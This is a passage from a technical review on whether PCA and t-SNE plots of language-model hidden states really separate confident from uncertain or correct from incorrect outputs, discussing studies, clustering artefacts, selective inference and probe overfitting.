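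The answer's probability did not help identify associated errors, because the model was as confident in them as in its correct answers. It identified unassociated errors well, and their output distributions also had much higher entropy. So the cluster in the t-SNE plot contains mostly uncertain outputs, and the mixed region contains confident ones, both right and wrong.

However, the cluster also contains mostly obscure people. The popularity score in the table is the number of monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page, and it identified unassociated errors about as well as the answer's probability did. Among the least viewed people, 94% of the answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most viewed, the figures were 34% and 14%, and 52% of the answers were correct. Colouring the same plot by popularity would probably give much the same picture. The uncertainty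 can still be real, since a model has good reason to be less sure about people who rarely appear in its training data. But a plot cannot show whether the hidden states encode uncertainty or only how familiar a name is.

Another problem is that the sorting rule selects unassociated errors for their weak dependence on the name, and a hidden state that contains little information about the name will vary less from person to person. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels make some of their attention results unsurprising. In response, they corrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token. This changed the output strongly for correct answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors. The result supports the idea that correct answers and associated errors come from the same process, although these interventions also measure how much the output depends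 on its input.

In a final experiment they trained the model to decline, using 1,000 unassociated errors with refusals as the desired replies and 1,000 correct answers to keep unchanged. Afterwards it declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, so it could learn to recognise that compact group. It declined 28% of those that had led to associated errors, no more than the 29.5% it declined of those it had answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type.

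### Why the uncertain answers lie close together

Cheang and colleagues attribute the compact cluster to the wording of the prompts. All questions about fathers are identical except for the name. When the name contributes little to the hidden state, the shared words dominate, so the hidden states for different people remain similar. A large contribution from the name moves each hidden state in a different direction.

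A simple model shows how large these contributions would have to be. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a shared part t and a part s that depends on the person. Suppose also that the parts for different people all have the same length and are at right angles to each other and to t. The cosine similarity of two hidden states is then

cosine = |t|² / (|t|² + |s|²)

A similarity of 0.9 means the personal part is a third as long as the shared part. At 0.5 the two are equally long, and at 0.2 the personal part is twice as long. Between the early layers and layer 25, the personal part would grow sixfold relative to the shared part for correct answers and associated errors, and threefold for unassociated errors. Even the uncertain answers would therefore contain a good deal of information about the person.

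The explanation is plausible and testable. The study used only four templates, one each for father, mother, spouse and date of birth. If the shared wording holds the cluster together, the cluster should break up when researchers ask the same questions in many different ways. Even without new prompts, comparing similarities within and between the four templates would be informative. If each template contributed the same number of hidden states, an overall average of 0.5 could arise from a similarity of 0.8 within templates and 0.4 between them. The "uncertain cluster" would then be four clusters, one per template.

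The cluster may also form because a model with no information about a person produces the same spread of common first names every time. Only a few layers separate late hidden states from the output, so similar outputs tend to go with similar hidden states. The template could still be the original cause, because it calls for a name. But in that case, rewording the question would leave the cluster largely intact as long as the model kept producing the same spread of names.

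In the P(True) figure of Chen and colleagues, the confident cases form the dense group, whereas in LLaMA-3-8B the uncertain ones do. The two studies differ in model, data, projection and measure of confidence, and any of these could explain the difference. One possible reason is the number of different next tokens in each group. In a self-rating prompt, all cases with high P(True) lead to the same token, "True". When a model completes a sentence about someone's father, each confident case leads to a different name, while the uncertain cases share an output.

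If this is right, a group's density indicates how similar its outputs are, not how confident the model is. But firm "False" verdicts also share a token, so they should form a dense group too. The explanation therefore fits the P(True) figure only if the low-scoring cases lead to a mixture of tokens or cover a wide range of scores. One could test this explanation by recording two hidden states for each question in the same model, one just before it answers and one just before it rates its answer. The uncertain cases should form the dense group in the first set of states, and the confident cases should form it in the second.

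### Refusals as confident text

Refusals are a useful test case because they express ignorance in nearly identical words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B, an open 28-layer model from Alibaba, on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. More than half of the questions were about events after the model's supposed knowledge cutoff. The model answered 235 questions correctly, declined 147 and answered 402 wrongly. Kazei calls the wrong answers confabulations, a term for plausible inventions that the speaker does not recognise as wrong.

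Kazei applied PCA to the hidden state at the last prompt token and coloured the points by what the model went on to do. At layer 14, correct answers, refusals and wrong answers were heavily mixed. At layer 28, the refusals formed a distinct cluster, with the correct answers on the opposite side. A tight group of confident wrong answers also stood apart.

The refusals would count as confident by token probability. For each answer, Kazei averaged the log-probabilities of its tokens and converted the result back to a probability. The typical value was about 0.90 for correct answers and 0.86 for the rest, with a large overlap. The most confident refusals and the most confident wrong answers both reached about 0.95. One of those wrong answers named Konrad Adenauer, instead of Willy Brandt, as the West German chancellor from 1969 to 1974. If we coloured the layer-28 plot by token probability, many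 refusals would have the same colour as confident wrong answers, even though a refusal is a statement that the model does not know.

The refusals form a compact group, which fits the idea that a shared output makes hidden states similar. Nearly all of them begin with "As of", usually followed by a remark about the knowledge cutoff. Before the final normalisation, the lengths of their hidden states vary by about 5% around their average, compared with 11% for wrong answers and 19% for correct ones. The tight group of confident errors is harder to interpret. Kazei searched 32,768 features, which are directions that another network had learned from the base model's activations, and found none that marked wrong answers in general, so the group may reflect something else those answers share, such as their wording or topic.

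A separation between refusals and other replies is unsurprising at layer 28, just before the output, so an earlier layer is more informative. Ten layers earlier, at layer 18, a classifier using only the first two components could already tell refusals from wrong answers with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for always guessing "wrong".

The questions could also produce such a pattern. All 147 refusals were to questions about events after the cutoff, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. Kazei therefore compared refusals only with wrong answers to questions about events after the cutoff. A classifier using the hidden states reached 87.0% accuracy, while the best classifier using only the question text reached 77.4%. The hidden states thus contain information about the coming refusal that simple features of the question do not.

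In the PCA plot, however, some of the distance between refusals and wrong answers reflects the topics of the questions and how recent the events are, according to Kazei. At layer 28, the line connecting the centres of the two groups lies almost entirely in the plane of the plot. The direction that best separates individual cases does not, and it is at 63 degrees to that line. Treating the gap in the plot as the model's "refusal direction" would therefore mix refusal with topic and recency.

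### Right and wrong answers supplied by researchers

In some studies the model does not answer at all. The researchers add a right or wrong answer to the question, let the model read it, and record the hidden state at the end. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, did this with three LLaMA-2 models. They took the last-layer hidden state at the end of the question, then measured how far it moved after a right answer and after a wrong one. Their "awareness score" is

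awareness = cos(question, question + wrong answer) − cos(question, question + right answer)

A positive score means the right answer moved the hidden state further than the wrong one did. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions, the average scores were small but clearly positive, from 0.035 to 0.051. Duan and colleagues then used PCA to find the main direction of movement for each type of answer. For the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter model, the vocabulary entries closest to the "right" direction included "Correct" and "Right", while those closest to the "wrong" direction included "False". The work is a forerunner of the scatter plots, although it analysed similarities and directions rather than groups of points.

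However, the sign of the score varied. On HaluEval, a dataset that pairs right answers with invented ones, the same chat model had an average score of −0.162. The researchers marked this as not significant because they tested only for positive scores, but the t-statistic of −23.94 indicates a very clear effect in the opposite direction. When they put a relevant Wikipedia passage before the question, the score rose to 0.074, so the measure evidently depends on more than whether the answer is true.

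*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* extends this design to many layers. The study covers Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, quantized to store each weight in only four bits so that the models fit on a small graphics card. It uses four datasets of 400 items each and takes the hidden state at the last token of the supplied answer. Linear probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.904 at the best layer in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

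The scatter plots are much less consistent. For each combination, the paper shows PCA and t-SNE plots at the layer where the distance between the centres of the two classes is largest relative to the spread within them. In six of the 12 combinations, this is layer 0, where true and false answers overlap heavily. Layer 0 is the output of the embedding table, before attention adds any context, so the hidden state there depends only on the final token. Two answers that end in the same token therefore have identical hidden states. On TruthfulQA, PCA separates true from false answers fairly clearly at the layers where probes did best, which are layer 14 of Llama and layer 19 of Qwen.

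The overlapping plots therefore do not count against a signal in the middle layers. The choice of layer can change the conclusion, even when a researcher follows a reasonable numerical rule. Someone who saw only the layer-0 plots would conclude that the models do not distinguish true from false answers, while the layer-14 plot suggests that they do.

These plots are also only indirectly about confidence. The same paper tested two methods that sample several answers to a question and measure how much they differ. Neither method separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC above 0.541. This is expected when the right and wrong answers belong to the same question, because sampling measures how unsure the model is about the question and so gives both answers about the same score.

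The separation could also reflect another kind of confidence, the probability the model assigns to each answer. After "The capital of France is", a model assigns a much higher probability to "Paris" than to "Berlin", one of the false answers in the paper's synthetic dataset. The hidden state after "Berlin" may reflect only that the word was unlikely. Separating truth from plausibility would require false answers that the model rates as probable as the true ones. Cheang and colleagues come close to this with their associated errors, and there the groups overlap.

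### Clusters in a reasoning model

Two dimensions may be too few to show a grouping, so researchers can also look for clusters directly in a larger space. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model had to move through a small grid, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Before each move it wrote out its reasoning, often in more than a thousand tokens. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points, forced the model to choose a direction, and recorded the probability of each move.

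They averaged the layer-15 hidden states of the tokens in each sentence of reasoning. For a sample of 25,000 sentences, they used PCA to reduce each average from 2,880 numbers to 100, which retained 78% of the variance. They scaled the resulting vectors to equal length and divided the sentences into 12 groups with K-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing.

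In one of the 12 groups, the model already gave an average probability of 0.933 to the move it eventually made. The average probability of the eventual move rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter, so any group made up mainly of late sentences would have a high average. This group became more common after the model had settled on a move, so timing is a simpler explanation for its high average than a cluster of confident hidden states.

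A different group of hidden states passed a stricter test, in which Okcu and colleagues compared the sentences where the model's preferred move became final with sentences at matching positions in the same reasoning. The group accounted for 14.0% of the sentences where the preference settled and 5.9% of the matched ones. It was also more common than expected when the preferred move changed, either from good to bad or from bad to good. The group therefore seems to be related to settling on or changing a move, not to whether the move is good.

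K-means would divide even a smooth cloud into 12 groups, so its output isn't evidence of gaps between these groups. The researchers also tried HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and leaves the rest unassigned. It left 77.1% of the sentences unassigned. They preferred K-means because it assigns every sentence to a group, which is reasonable for counting how often different types of hidden state occur. But the HDBSCAN result is more relevant to whether the states form clusters or gradients, and it suggests that most of this model's hidden states vary without clear gaps.

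### Belief and truth

Confidence plots place confident errors such as "Sydney" among the correct answers. A common objection is that the plots therefore miss the cases a user would want to know about. The usual reply is that uncertainty measures belief, not truth, so an accurate plot of the model's beliefs should place "Sydney" among its confident answers.

Kazei similarly distinguishes refusal from correctness. A model's late hidden states must contain whatever leads it to refuse, because refusing is something the model does, but they need not represent whether an answer is correct, because that depends on how the answer relates to the world. The results for Qwen3-1.7B fit this distinction. A classifier using the hidden states outperformed the best text-based classifier by 7.4 percentage points at telling refusals from wrong answers, but by only 2.4 points at telling correct answers from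 all others, which is within the variation between test runs. For Llama-3.2-3B, however, the improvement on correctness was 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions, so some models apparently do represent something related to correctness.

The associated errors of LLaMA-3-8B also support the reply. The model is as confident in them as in its correct answers, and their hidden states are just as mixed. We would expect this if the hidden states mainly follow belief. It also fits the finding in *The Confidence Manifold* that clusters formed without labels are almost uninformative about correctness.

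The reply has limits, because beliefs can be more or less well calibrated. Of the 4,912 correct answers and associated errors, 71% are correct. If the model gave these answers an average probability of about 0.71, its confidence would match its accuracy on average. If the average were 0.95, the model would be seriously overconfident, but the plot would look the same. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the probabilities with the share of correct answers.

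The reply also assumes that the output reflects all the information available to the model. The probe on LLaMA-3-8B gives some reason to doubt this. It separated associated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.49 for the answer's probability. The model's hidden states may therefore contain information about uncertainty that the output does not express. But the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled examples, and may instead have learned which kinds of question the model gets wrong more often, such as naming spouses rather than fathers. A test that compares answers of equal probability would therefore also have to hold the type of question and the person's fame constant.

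## Whether the clusters survive changes of method

Anyone who plots confident and uncertain outputs has to choose which cases to keep, how to project them, how to measure confidence and which layer to use. Each choice can create the appearance of clusters or hide real ones. Clusters that disappear when the analyst makes a different reasonable choice are weak evidence about the model.

### Cutting a gradient in two

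Suppose a model's log-odds of "True" against "False" follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4. The distribution has no gap, and it peaks at 0, where P(True) is 0.5. Yet about 58% of the outputs have a P(True) below 0.1 or above 0.9, because converting log-odds to probabilities compresses large values. For example, log-odds of 3, 6 and 12 all become probabilities above 0.95.

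If an analyst plots only that 58%, the plot has an empty band 4.4 log-odds units wide. The band is empty because the analyst left out the other 42% of the outputs, which come from the densest part of the curve.

A histogram of P(True) shows how many intermediate cases there are, but it can't show whether the log-odds have a gap. The log-odds in this bell curve have only one peak, but the histogram has two tall ones, because the lowest and highest tenths of the probability scale each contain 29% of the outputs, while the range from 0.4 to 0.6 contains 8%.

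Silhouette scores don't show whether the hidden states form separate clusters either. If we split the bell curve at 0 and keep every case, the two halves have an average score of about 0.55 along that axis. Leaving out the middle 42% raises it to about 0.77. The score measures how well a given grouping fits the distances between points, and the two halves of a one-dimensional gradient fit them fairly well.

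To tell a cluster from a gradient, we have to keep the middle cases and look at the density along the axis that supposedly separates the groups. Two clusters produce two peaks with a sparse region between them. The dip test finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the data and measures the largest difference between the two cumulative curves, which give the share of cases below each value. If samples of the same size from a flat distribution rarely produce a difference that large, the data probably have more than one peak.

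For P(True) at the last layer, the natural axis is the readout direction, and position along it is the log-odds, so the density check is a histogram of log-odds and doesn't require hidden states. For earlier layers, the analyst has to fit an axis to the data. With 500 cases in 5,120 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups perfectly, even with random labels. The analyst should therefore fit the axis on half of the questions and examine the density on the other half.

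A probe can also perform very well when there is no gap between the two groups. Two bell curves of equal size and width merge into a single peak when their means are no more than two standard deviations apart. At exactly two, the AUROC is 0.92. Even at an AUROC of 0.97, the density halfway between the groups is only about 20% lower than at the peaks.

*The Confidence Manifold* may be an example of this, although it studies correctness rather than confidence. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models, and the paper attributes the separation mainly to a shift in the average hidden state. Giving each class two or three centres instead of one worsened detection by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points, which suggests that each class forms a single cloud. The two clouds can overlap enough to leave no sparse region between them.

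### What t-SNE cannot show

The t-SNE method first turns distances into neighbour probabilities. For points i and j,

p(j | i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, the sum runs over all points other than i, and σᵢ is a width that the method chooses to match the perplexity. If we add a constant C to every squared distance, the numerator and every term of the denominator gain the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. The neighbour probabilities stay the same, and t-SNE uses nothing else about the data. With the same starting positions, it produces the same plot.

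Suppose two groups have squared distances of 1 between points in the same group and 4 between points in different groups. The distances are 1 and 2, so every point has a silhouette score of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to each squared distance leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged, but the distances become 10.05 and 10.20, and the silhouette score falls to about 0.015.

This could plausibly happen with hidden states. Adding 100 to every squared distance is equivalent to moving each point about 7.1 units along a direction of its own. A hidden state contains much that is specific to one question, and 5,120 dimensions leave plenty of room for such separate directions. t-SNE discards this variation, so a small difference between groups can look large. The groups in the example are real in both datasets, but the plot cannot show how little of the distance between points they account for.

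Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove a general version of this property. For any grouped dataset and any factor between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is the original score times that factor, and t-SNE has exactly the same possible final plots for both at every perplexity. A plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can therefore come from data with a score as close to 0 as we like. They also built such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and the two t-SNE plots were almost indistinguishable.

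Another of their theorems shows that for any two plots t-SNE can produce from a given number of points, there are two datasets that produce them and whose squared distances differ by as small a percentage as we like. To demonstrate this, they started with 200 points that were all the same distance from one another, and so had no clusters, and changed the distances very slightly. The resulting plots had strikingly different shapes. This result is relevant to hidden states because they are high-dimensional, and distances between high-dimensional points are often nearly equal.

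t-SNE can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated clearly, and added one point at the overall average. In so many dimensions, that point was the nearest neighbour of most others, and the two clusters disappeared from the plot. The PCA plot still showed them.

t-SNE also represents outliers poorly. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for large datasets, it cannot place a single point much farther from the remaining points than about 3.3 times their diameter (or about 3.3 units, if that diameter is below 1). In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. Chen and colleagues, who claim that low P(True) marks outliers, used PCA. A t-SNE plot would be a poor test of that claim.

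UMAP, another popular method based on neighbours, also produced similar plots when Bergam and colleagues applied it to the cell data and the impostor, although the clusters changed position. The exact invariance also fails for t-SNE when researchers first reduce the data with PCA, as they often do, but datasets with very different silhouette scores still gave similar plots.

Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, explain that t-SNE and UMAP group points while positioning them in the plot. In its early phase, t-SNE exaggerates the attraction between neighbours, and on weakly clustered data this phase must end soon enough to avoid creating false clusters. Coda and colleagues instead cluster the data in the full space, project each cluster separately and then arrange the clusters with rotations, reflections and shifts. The analyst sets any extra space between clusters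 with a parameter, so readers can know how much of the gap was added. But if the first step uses K-means, it will still split a continuous gradient into separate clusters.

When a t-SNE or UMAP plot doesn't match the expected grouping, one can inspect the neighbour graph that the method builds before drawing the plot. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) proposes two measures for this. Precision is the weighted share of a point's links that lead to points with the same label, and recall is the share of same-label points it links to. If the graph mixes confident and uncertain cases, no later step can reliably separate them. If the graph separates them but the plot doesn't, the problem is in the drawing step.

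### Arches in PCA plots

Coda and colleagues also show that PCA can hide clusters. They generated ten well-separated groups, all equally far apart, in ten dimensions, and the groups overlapped heavily in the first two principal components.

PCA can also bend a single gradient into an arch. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) studied this effect in the 2005 votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives. They used multidimensional scaling, a method related to PCA, and found two horseshoe-shaped curves, one for each party. PCA gave similar results. They showed that such curves arise when the cases have a single order, here legislators from left to right, and the data measure only short distances accurately.

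In an idealised version, each case has a position t, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first component is cos(πt) and the second is cos(2πt), which equals 2cos²(πt) − 1, so the second depends entirely on the first and the points form a parabola. The points are densest at its ends. The two outermost tenths of the horizontal axis together contain 41% of the points, while the central fifth contains 13%. A reader could easily see two dense groups joined by a sparse middle, although the cases are evenly spaced along t.

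Some representations in language models are curved. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) predicts and finds that historical years form an open, curved loop whose components oscillate with time. The hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B followed a curve as the spread of its predictions grew. If hidden states follow a curve as confidence changes, a PCA plot may show confident cases at one end of an arch and uncertain cases at the other. We should then measure density along the arch rather than the horizontal axis.

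Principal components alone can't distinguish these possibilities. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) shows that a bell-shaped cloud, a mixture of several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur can all have the same principal components.

Differences in vector length could also produce a strong first component. Cheang and colleagues found that the hidden states at a person's name were about 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors than for correct answers. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) checks for this by correlating the first component with vector length at one layer and repeating the PCA after scaling every vector to length 1.

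### Which outputs count as uncertain

Even with the projection fixed, the colours depend on the measure of confidence. Chen and colleagues compared the QASC questions that different measures ranked as most uncertain for Qwen2.5-32B. The most uncertain tenth by semantic entropy and the most uncertain tenth by P(True) had a Jaccard similarity of 0.080, meaning that 8% of the questions in at least one group were in both.

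This number is easier to interpret as a share of each group. If two groups of equal size have a Jaccard similarity of J, each group shares 2J/(1 + J) of its members with the other. The table compares these shares with the share expected for two random groups.

| Most uncertain questions in each group | Jaccard similarity | Share in common | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.080 | 15% | 10% |
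| 20% | 0.159 | 27% | 20% |
| 30% | 0.229 | 37% | 30% |

About 85% of the questions in the most uncertain tenth by semantic entropy fall outside the most uncertain tenth by P(True), so the overlap is only slightly greater than chance. If the two measures followed a joint normal distribution, this overlap would correspond to a correlation of about 0.14 to 0.18. The uncertain group in a plot coloured by P(True) therefore contains mostly different questions from the uncertain group under semantic entropy. Recolouring the same points by semantic entropy might show another grouping or none.

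We should expect semantic entropy and P(True) to disagree sometimes. If a model answers "Sydney" ten times and then firmly rejects that answer, its semantic entropy is 0 but its uncertainty according to P(True) is close to 1. Yet measures based on sampled answers also disagree with each other. Chen and colleagues included a score that estimates the number of different meanings from the similarities between answers. The 10% of questions that were most uncertain by this score included only 24% of those in the top 10% by semantic entropy, and 37% of those in the top 10% by P(True).

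Chen and colleagues present the low overlap as evidence against current uncertainty measures. It is also a reason for caution about their PCA figure, which shows where hidden states with high and low P(True) lie but not whether other measures would divide them the same way.

### Other differences between the groups

Differences in topic alone can make hidden states appear to separate confident from uncertain outputs. Suppose half the questions are about chemistry and half about geography, and the model gives a low P(True) to 80% of its chemistry answers and 20% of its geography answers. Hidden states usually differ by subject, so the plot shows two clusters, one mostly uncertain and one mostly confident. The subject alone predicts low P(True) with an AUROC of 0.80. Within each subject, though, the hidden states may be unrelated to confidence.

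Question length can have the same effect if the model is less confident on longer questions. To rule this out for its probes, *The Confidence Manifold* balanced the lengths in one test, and in another removed the part of the signal that length could predict. The paper also kept all answers to the same question together when dividing the data, so that a probe could not score well just because a question had appeared in its training data.

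Prompt templates need a similar check, because shared wording may explain the tight cluster of unassociated errors in LLaMA-3-8B. The predicted token may also explain some of the separation, especially in layers near the output. Comparing only cases with the same most probable token would show how much separation remains.

An analyst who searches through many layers may also find separation by chance. If each of 64 layers had an independent 5% chance of showing a spurious separation, the chance of finding at least one would be 96%. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so the real risk is lower. Even with only ten effectively independent layers, though, it would be 40%.

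*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* chooses the layer for each plot by separation ratio. This rule needs no trained probe, but it uses the labels, so the chosen plot overstates the typical separation. Kazei instead shows two layers, with quite different results.

When the signal is strong, choosing a layer by its results may introduce little bias, but the analyst has to check. *The Confidence Manifold* also selected layers within the training data and measured performance on separate questions. It estimated the bias from selection at +0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large, which is small compared with their AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.84.

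### Testing groups on the data that defined them

An ordinary significance test will nearly always find a difference between two groups produced by a clustering algorithm, even when the data form a single group. If we draw 100 points from one bell curve and split them at the midpoint, the averages of the halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. The usual t-statistic is about 13, and anything above 2 normally counts as significant. The test assumes that we chose the groups before seeing the data, but we used the data to choose groups that are far apart.

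Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated 2,000 datasets of pure noise, divided each into three clusters, and applied a standard test for a difference between a random pair. The false positive rate was far too high. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) describes the same problem for tests of single features, and *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) uses the term "double dipping" for the general practice of choosing a question and answering it with the same data.

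Splitting the data does not prevent false positives when testing whether clusters differ. Gao and colleagues formed clusters on one half of the points and assigned each point in the other half to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, but false positives remained because each new point's own coordinates determined its cluster. They propose a p-value that accounts for the clustering. It is the probability, among datasets where the algorithm would have found the same clusters, that the cluster averages would differ at least as much as observed if there were no true difference.

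The basic form of this correction requires knowing how much the data vary by chance. *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026) finds that estimating this variation creates a trade-off between avoiding false positives and detecting real differences. A few hundred questions give a very poor estimate of the covariance of 5,120 numbers, so these tests would be hard to use on raw hidden states.

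Plotting last-layer hidden states by high and low P(True) is circular in the same way, even without a clustering algorithm, because the last hidden state determines whether each case's P(True) is high or low. Testing new questions doesn't remove the circularity, because their last hidden states determine their groups too.

A fair test compares the clusters on a variable that was not used to form them. For example, one could cluster the hidden states without labels and then check whether the clusters differ in semantic entropy or in the share of correct answers. That variable also must not influence any of the settings, such as the number of clusters. *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis* (2026) reports a K-means analysis in which the researchers chose the number of clusters by how close each cluster's hallucination rate came to 0%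 or 100%. This favours clusters that appear to separate hallucinations, but the researchers still found no obvious pattern.

That study also included vectors from five layers for each hallucinated response but from 32 layers for every other response. This difference alone could give the clusters different hallucination rates if they group vectors by layer.

### A checking procedure

The following checks would address most of these problems for a plot of hidden states coloured by P(True):

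1. Choose the layer, token position and other settings on half of the questions, and report the results on the other half.
2. Keep every case and colour the points by log-odds on a continuous scale.
3. Plot the density of the log-odds and apply the dip test. For earlier layers, do the same along an axis fitted on the first half of the questions.
4. Measure the separation in the full space, and repeat the PCA with all vectors scaled to the same length. If the analysis includes t-SNE or UMAP, try several settings and random starts.
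5. Simulate hidden states from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same average and covariance, and run the whole analysis on them. At the last layer, the readout direction also gives their log-odds. If the simulated plot shows equally clear groups, the original plot is not evidence of clusters.
6. Recolour the points by semantic entropy, topic, question length, template and predicted token.
7. Shuffle the P(True) values among cases that match on topic, length, template and predicted token, and measure the separation again. After 1,000 shuffles, the real separation should exceed at least 95% of the shuffled ones. Otherwise the matched features could explain it.

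As a further check, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting an uncertainty measure's performance across the whole range of a setting, because a single favourable value can hide instability. Their PCA figure could meet the same standard by showing the separation for every layer and for a range of P(True) cut-offs. The published figure identifies the model, the dataset and the projection, but includes none of the seven checks.

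Other published plots come with more supporting detail. Cheang and colleagues report two measures of cluster separation and results for a second model. Kazei checks how much the question text alone can predict, and *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* gives its rule for choosing layers. *The Confidence Manifold* has the most thorough controls, but applies them to probes for correctness. Okcu and colleagues' HDBSCAN analysis of gpt-oss-20b comes closest to a density test.

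## What classifiers trained on hidden states add

PCA finds the directions in which hidden states vary most, while a probe finds the direction that best predicts a label. A probe can therefore detect a difference that isn't visible in a PCA scatter plot. Suppose two topic axes again have variances of 25 and 9, while confident and uncertain cases differ along a third axis. On that axis, the group averages are 2 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. The third axis accounts for only about 3.5% of the total variance, so a two-component PCA plot omits it, but a probe that uses it separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.998.

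The same flexibility lets a probe find signals that don't exist. A linear probe computes w · h + b for a hidden state h. If h has 5,120 dimensions, the probe has 5,121 adjustable numbers, the weights in w and the constant b. Requiring an output of exactly +1 for one group and −1 for the other gives n equations in 5,121 unknowns for n examples. Unless some of the hidden states are redundant combinations of others, these equations have a solution for any set of labels when n is at most 5,121. Even with 10,242 examples, a linear probe can separate the two groups perfectly for half of all possible labellings.

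A perfect score on the training data is weak evidence that a probe will work on new questions. In *The Confidence Manifold*, a probe trained to separate GPT-2's right answers from its wrong ones had an AUROC of 1.00 on its training data, but the paper's GPT-2 probes scored between 0.75 and 0.80 on new questions.

Testing on new questions exposes most of this overfitting, but a probe can still memorise words that recur in them. To control for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used the same label wherever the word occurred. A probe could predict these labels in new sentences only by memorising words. The gap between its accuracy on the real and random labels, which they called selectivity, measures how much of its success goes beyond memorisation. For confidence, one could give each subject or prompt template a random label. If a probe reached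 an AUROC of 0.90 for high against low confidence and 0.85 for the random labels, it might mostly be recognising subjects or templates.

A probe should also predict correctness better than scores computed from the model's output, such as token probability, P(True) and output entropy. Otherwise, a probe on the last layers may only be recovering the next-token probabilities. A stricter test is to train one classifier on these scores alone and another on the scores plus the hidden state. If the second classifier does better on new questions, the hidden state adds information that the scores lack.

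### Two averages and a trained probe

*The Confidence Manifold* is the most detailed of these probing studies, but it uses "confidence" to mean a model's internal representation of whether an answer is correct. It covers 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model right and wrong answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, recorded the hidden state at the last token, and trained a logistic regression on those states to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On new questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.97 for Llama-3.2-3B. The classifier worked best on the last layer of the GPT-2 models and on layers roughly halfway to three-quarters of the way through the larger models.

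Most of the classifiers' advantage came from training on labels. Like the cluster-based score, other features that require no labels had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.62. These included the length of the hidden-state vector and how unusual it is compared with its neighbours. A label-free method that compares paired answers did better on some models, reaching 0.85 on Mistral-7B but only 0.54 on GPT-2.

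To find out how many dimensions the signal occupies, the researchers used partial least squares (PLS), a supervised relative of PCA. It finds the direction with the greatest covariance with the labels, removes what that direction explains, and repeats. Probes restricted to the leading PLS components did best with two to eight components, depending on the model, and did worse with more. GPT-2's score fell from 0.758 with three components to 0.621 with 32, although Qwen2.5-14B's fell only from 0.951 to 0.939.

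Within this small space, a simpler rule works about as well as a trained probe. It averages the hidden states of right and wrong answers separately, then checks which average a new answer's hidden state is closer to. In nine models, the rule's AUROC was within 0.02 of the linear probe's. With 400 labelled examples from Qwen2-7B, it reached 0.907, compared with 0.894 for logistic regression.

The rule compares distances to two centres, which amounts to a linear probe, and the researchers need labels to find those centres. It describes what an outside observer can do with the hidden states. The rule therefore doesn't support Chen and colleagues' view that the model itself measures distance to a centre of belief.

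A linear classifier ranks cases by their position along a single direction, however many components it uses, and extra components only tilt that direction. The result of two to eight dimensions therefore doesn't mean that correctness takes up to eight numbers to represent. The first PLS component is essentially the difference between the two averages. The paper's scores confirm this, since one PLS component and the difference of averages in the full space have the same AUROC to three decimals in all nine models with both results. Using eight components raises AUROC by 0.034 to 0.081. Later components increasingly fit noise in the training labels, which would explain the decline. If so, the best number of components depends partly on the number of labels and might rise with more data.

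The researchers also tested simpler explanations. A probe that used only the length of the answer reached an AUROC of 0.54. They then added phrases such as "To be precise" before the answers, and a probe trained on the original versions still scored 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. They conclude that the plausibility of the answer doesn't explain the result. However, the added phrases leave the answer itself unchanged and just as plausible, so the test rules out only a dependence on the opening words.

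### Ordinary questions and new datasets

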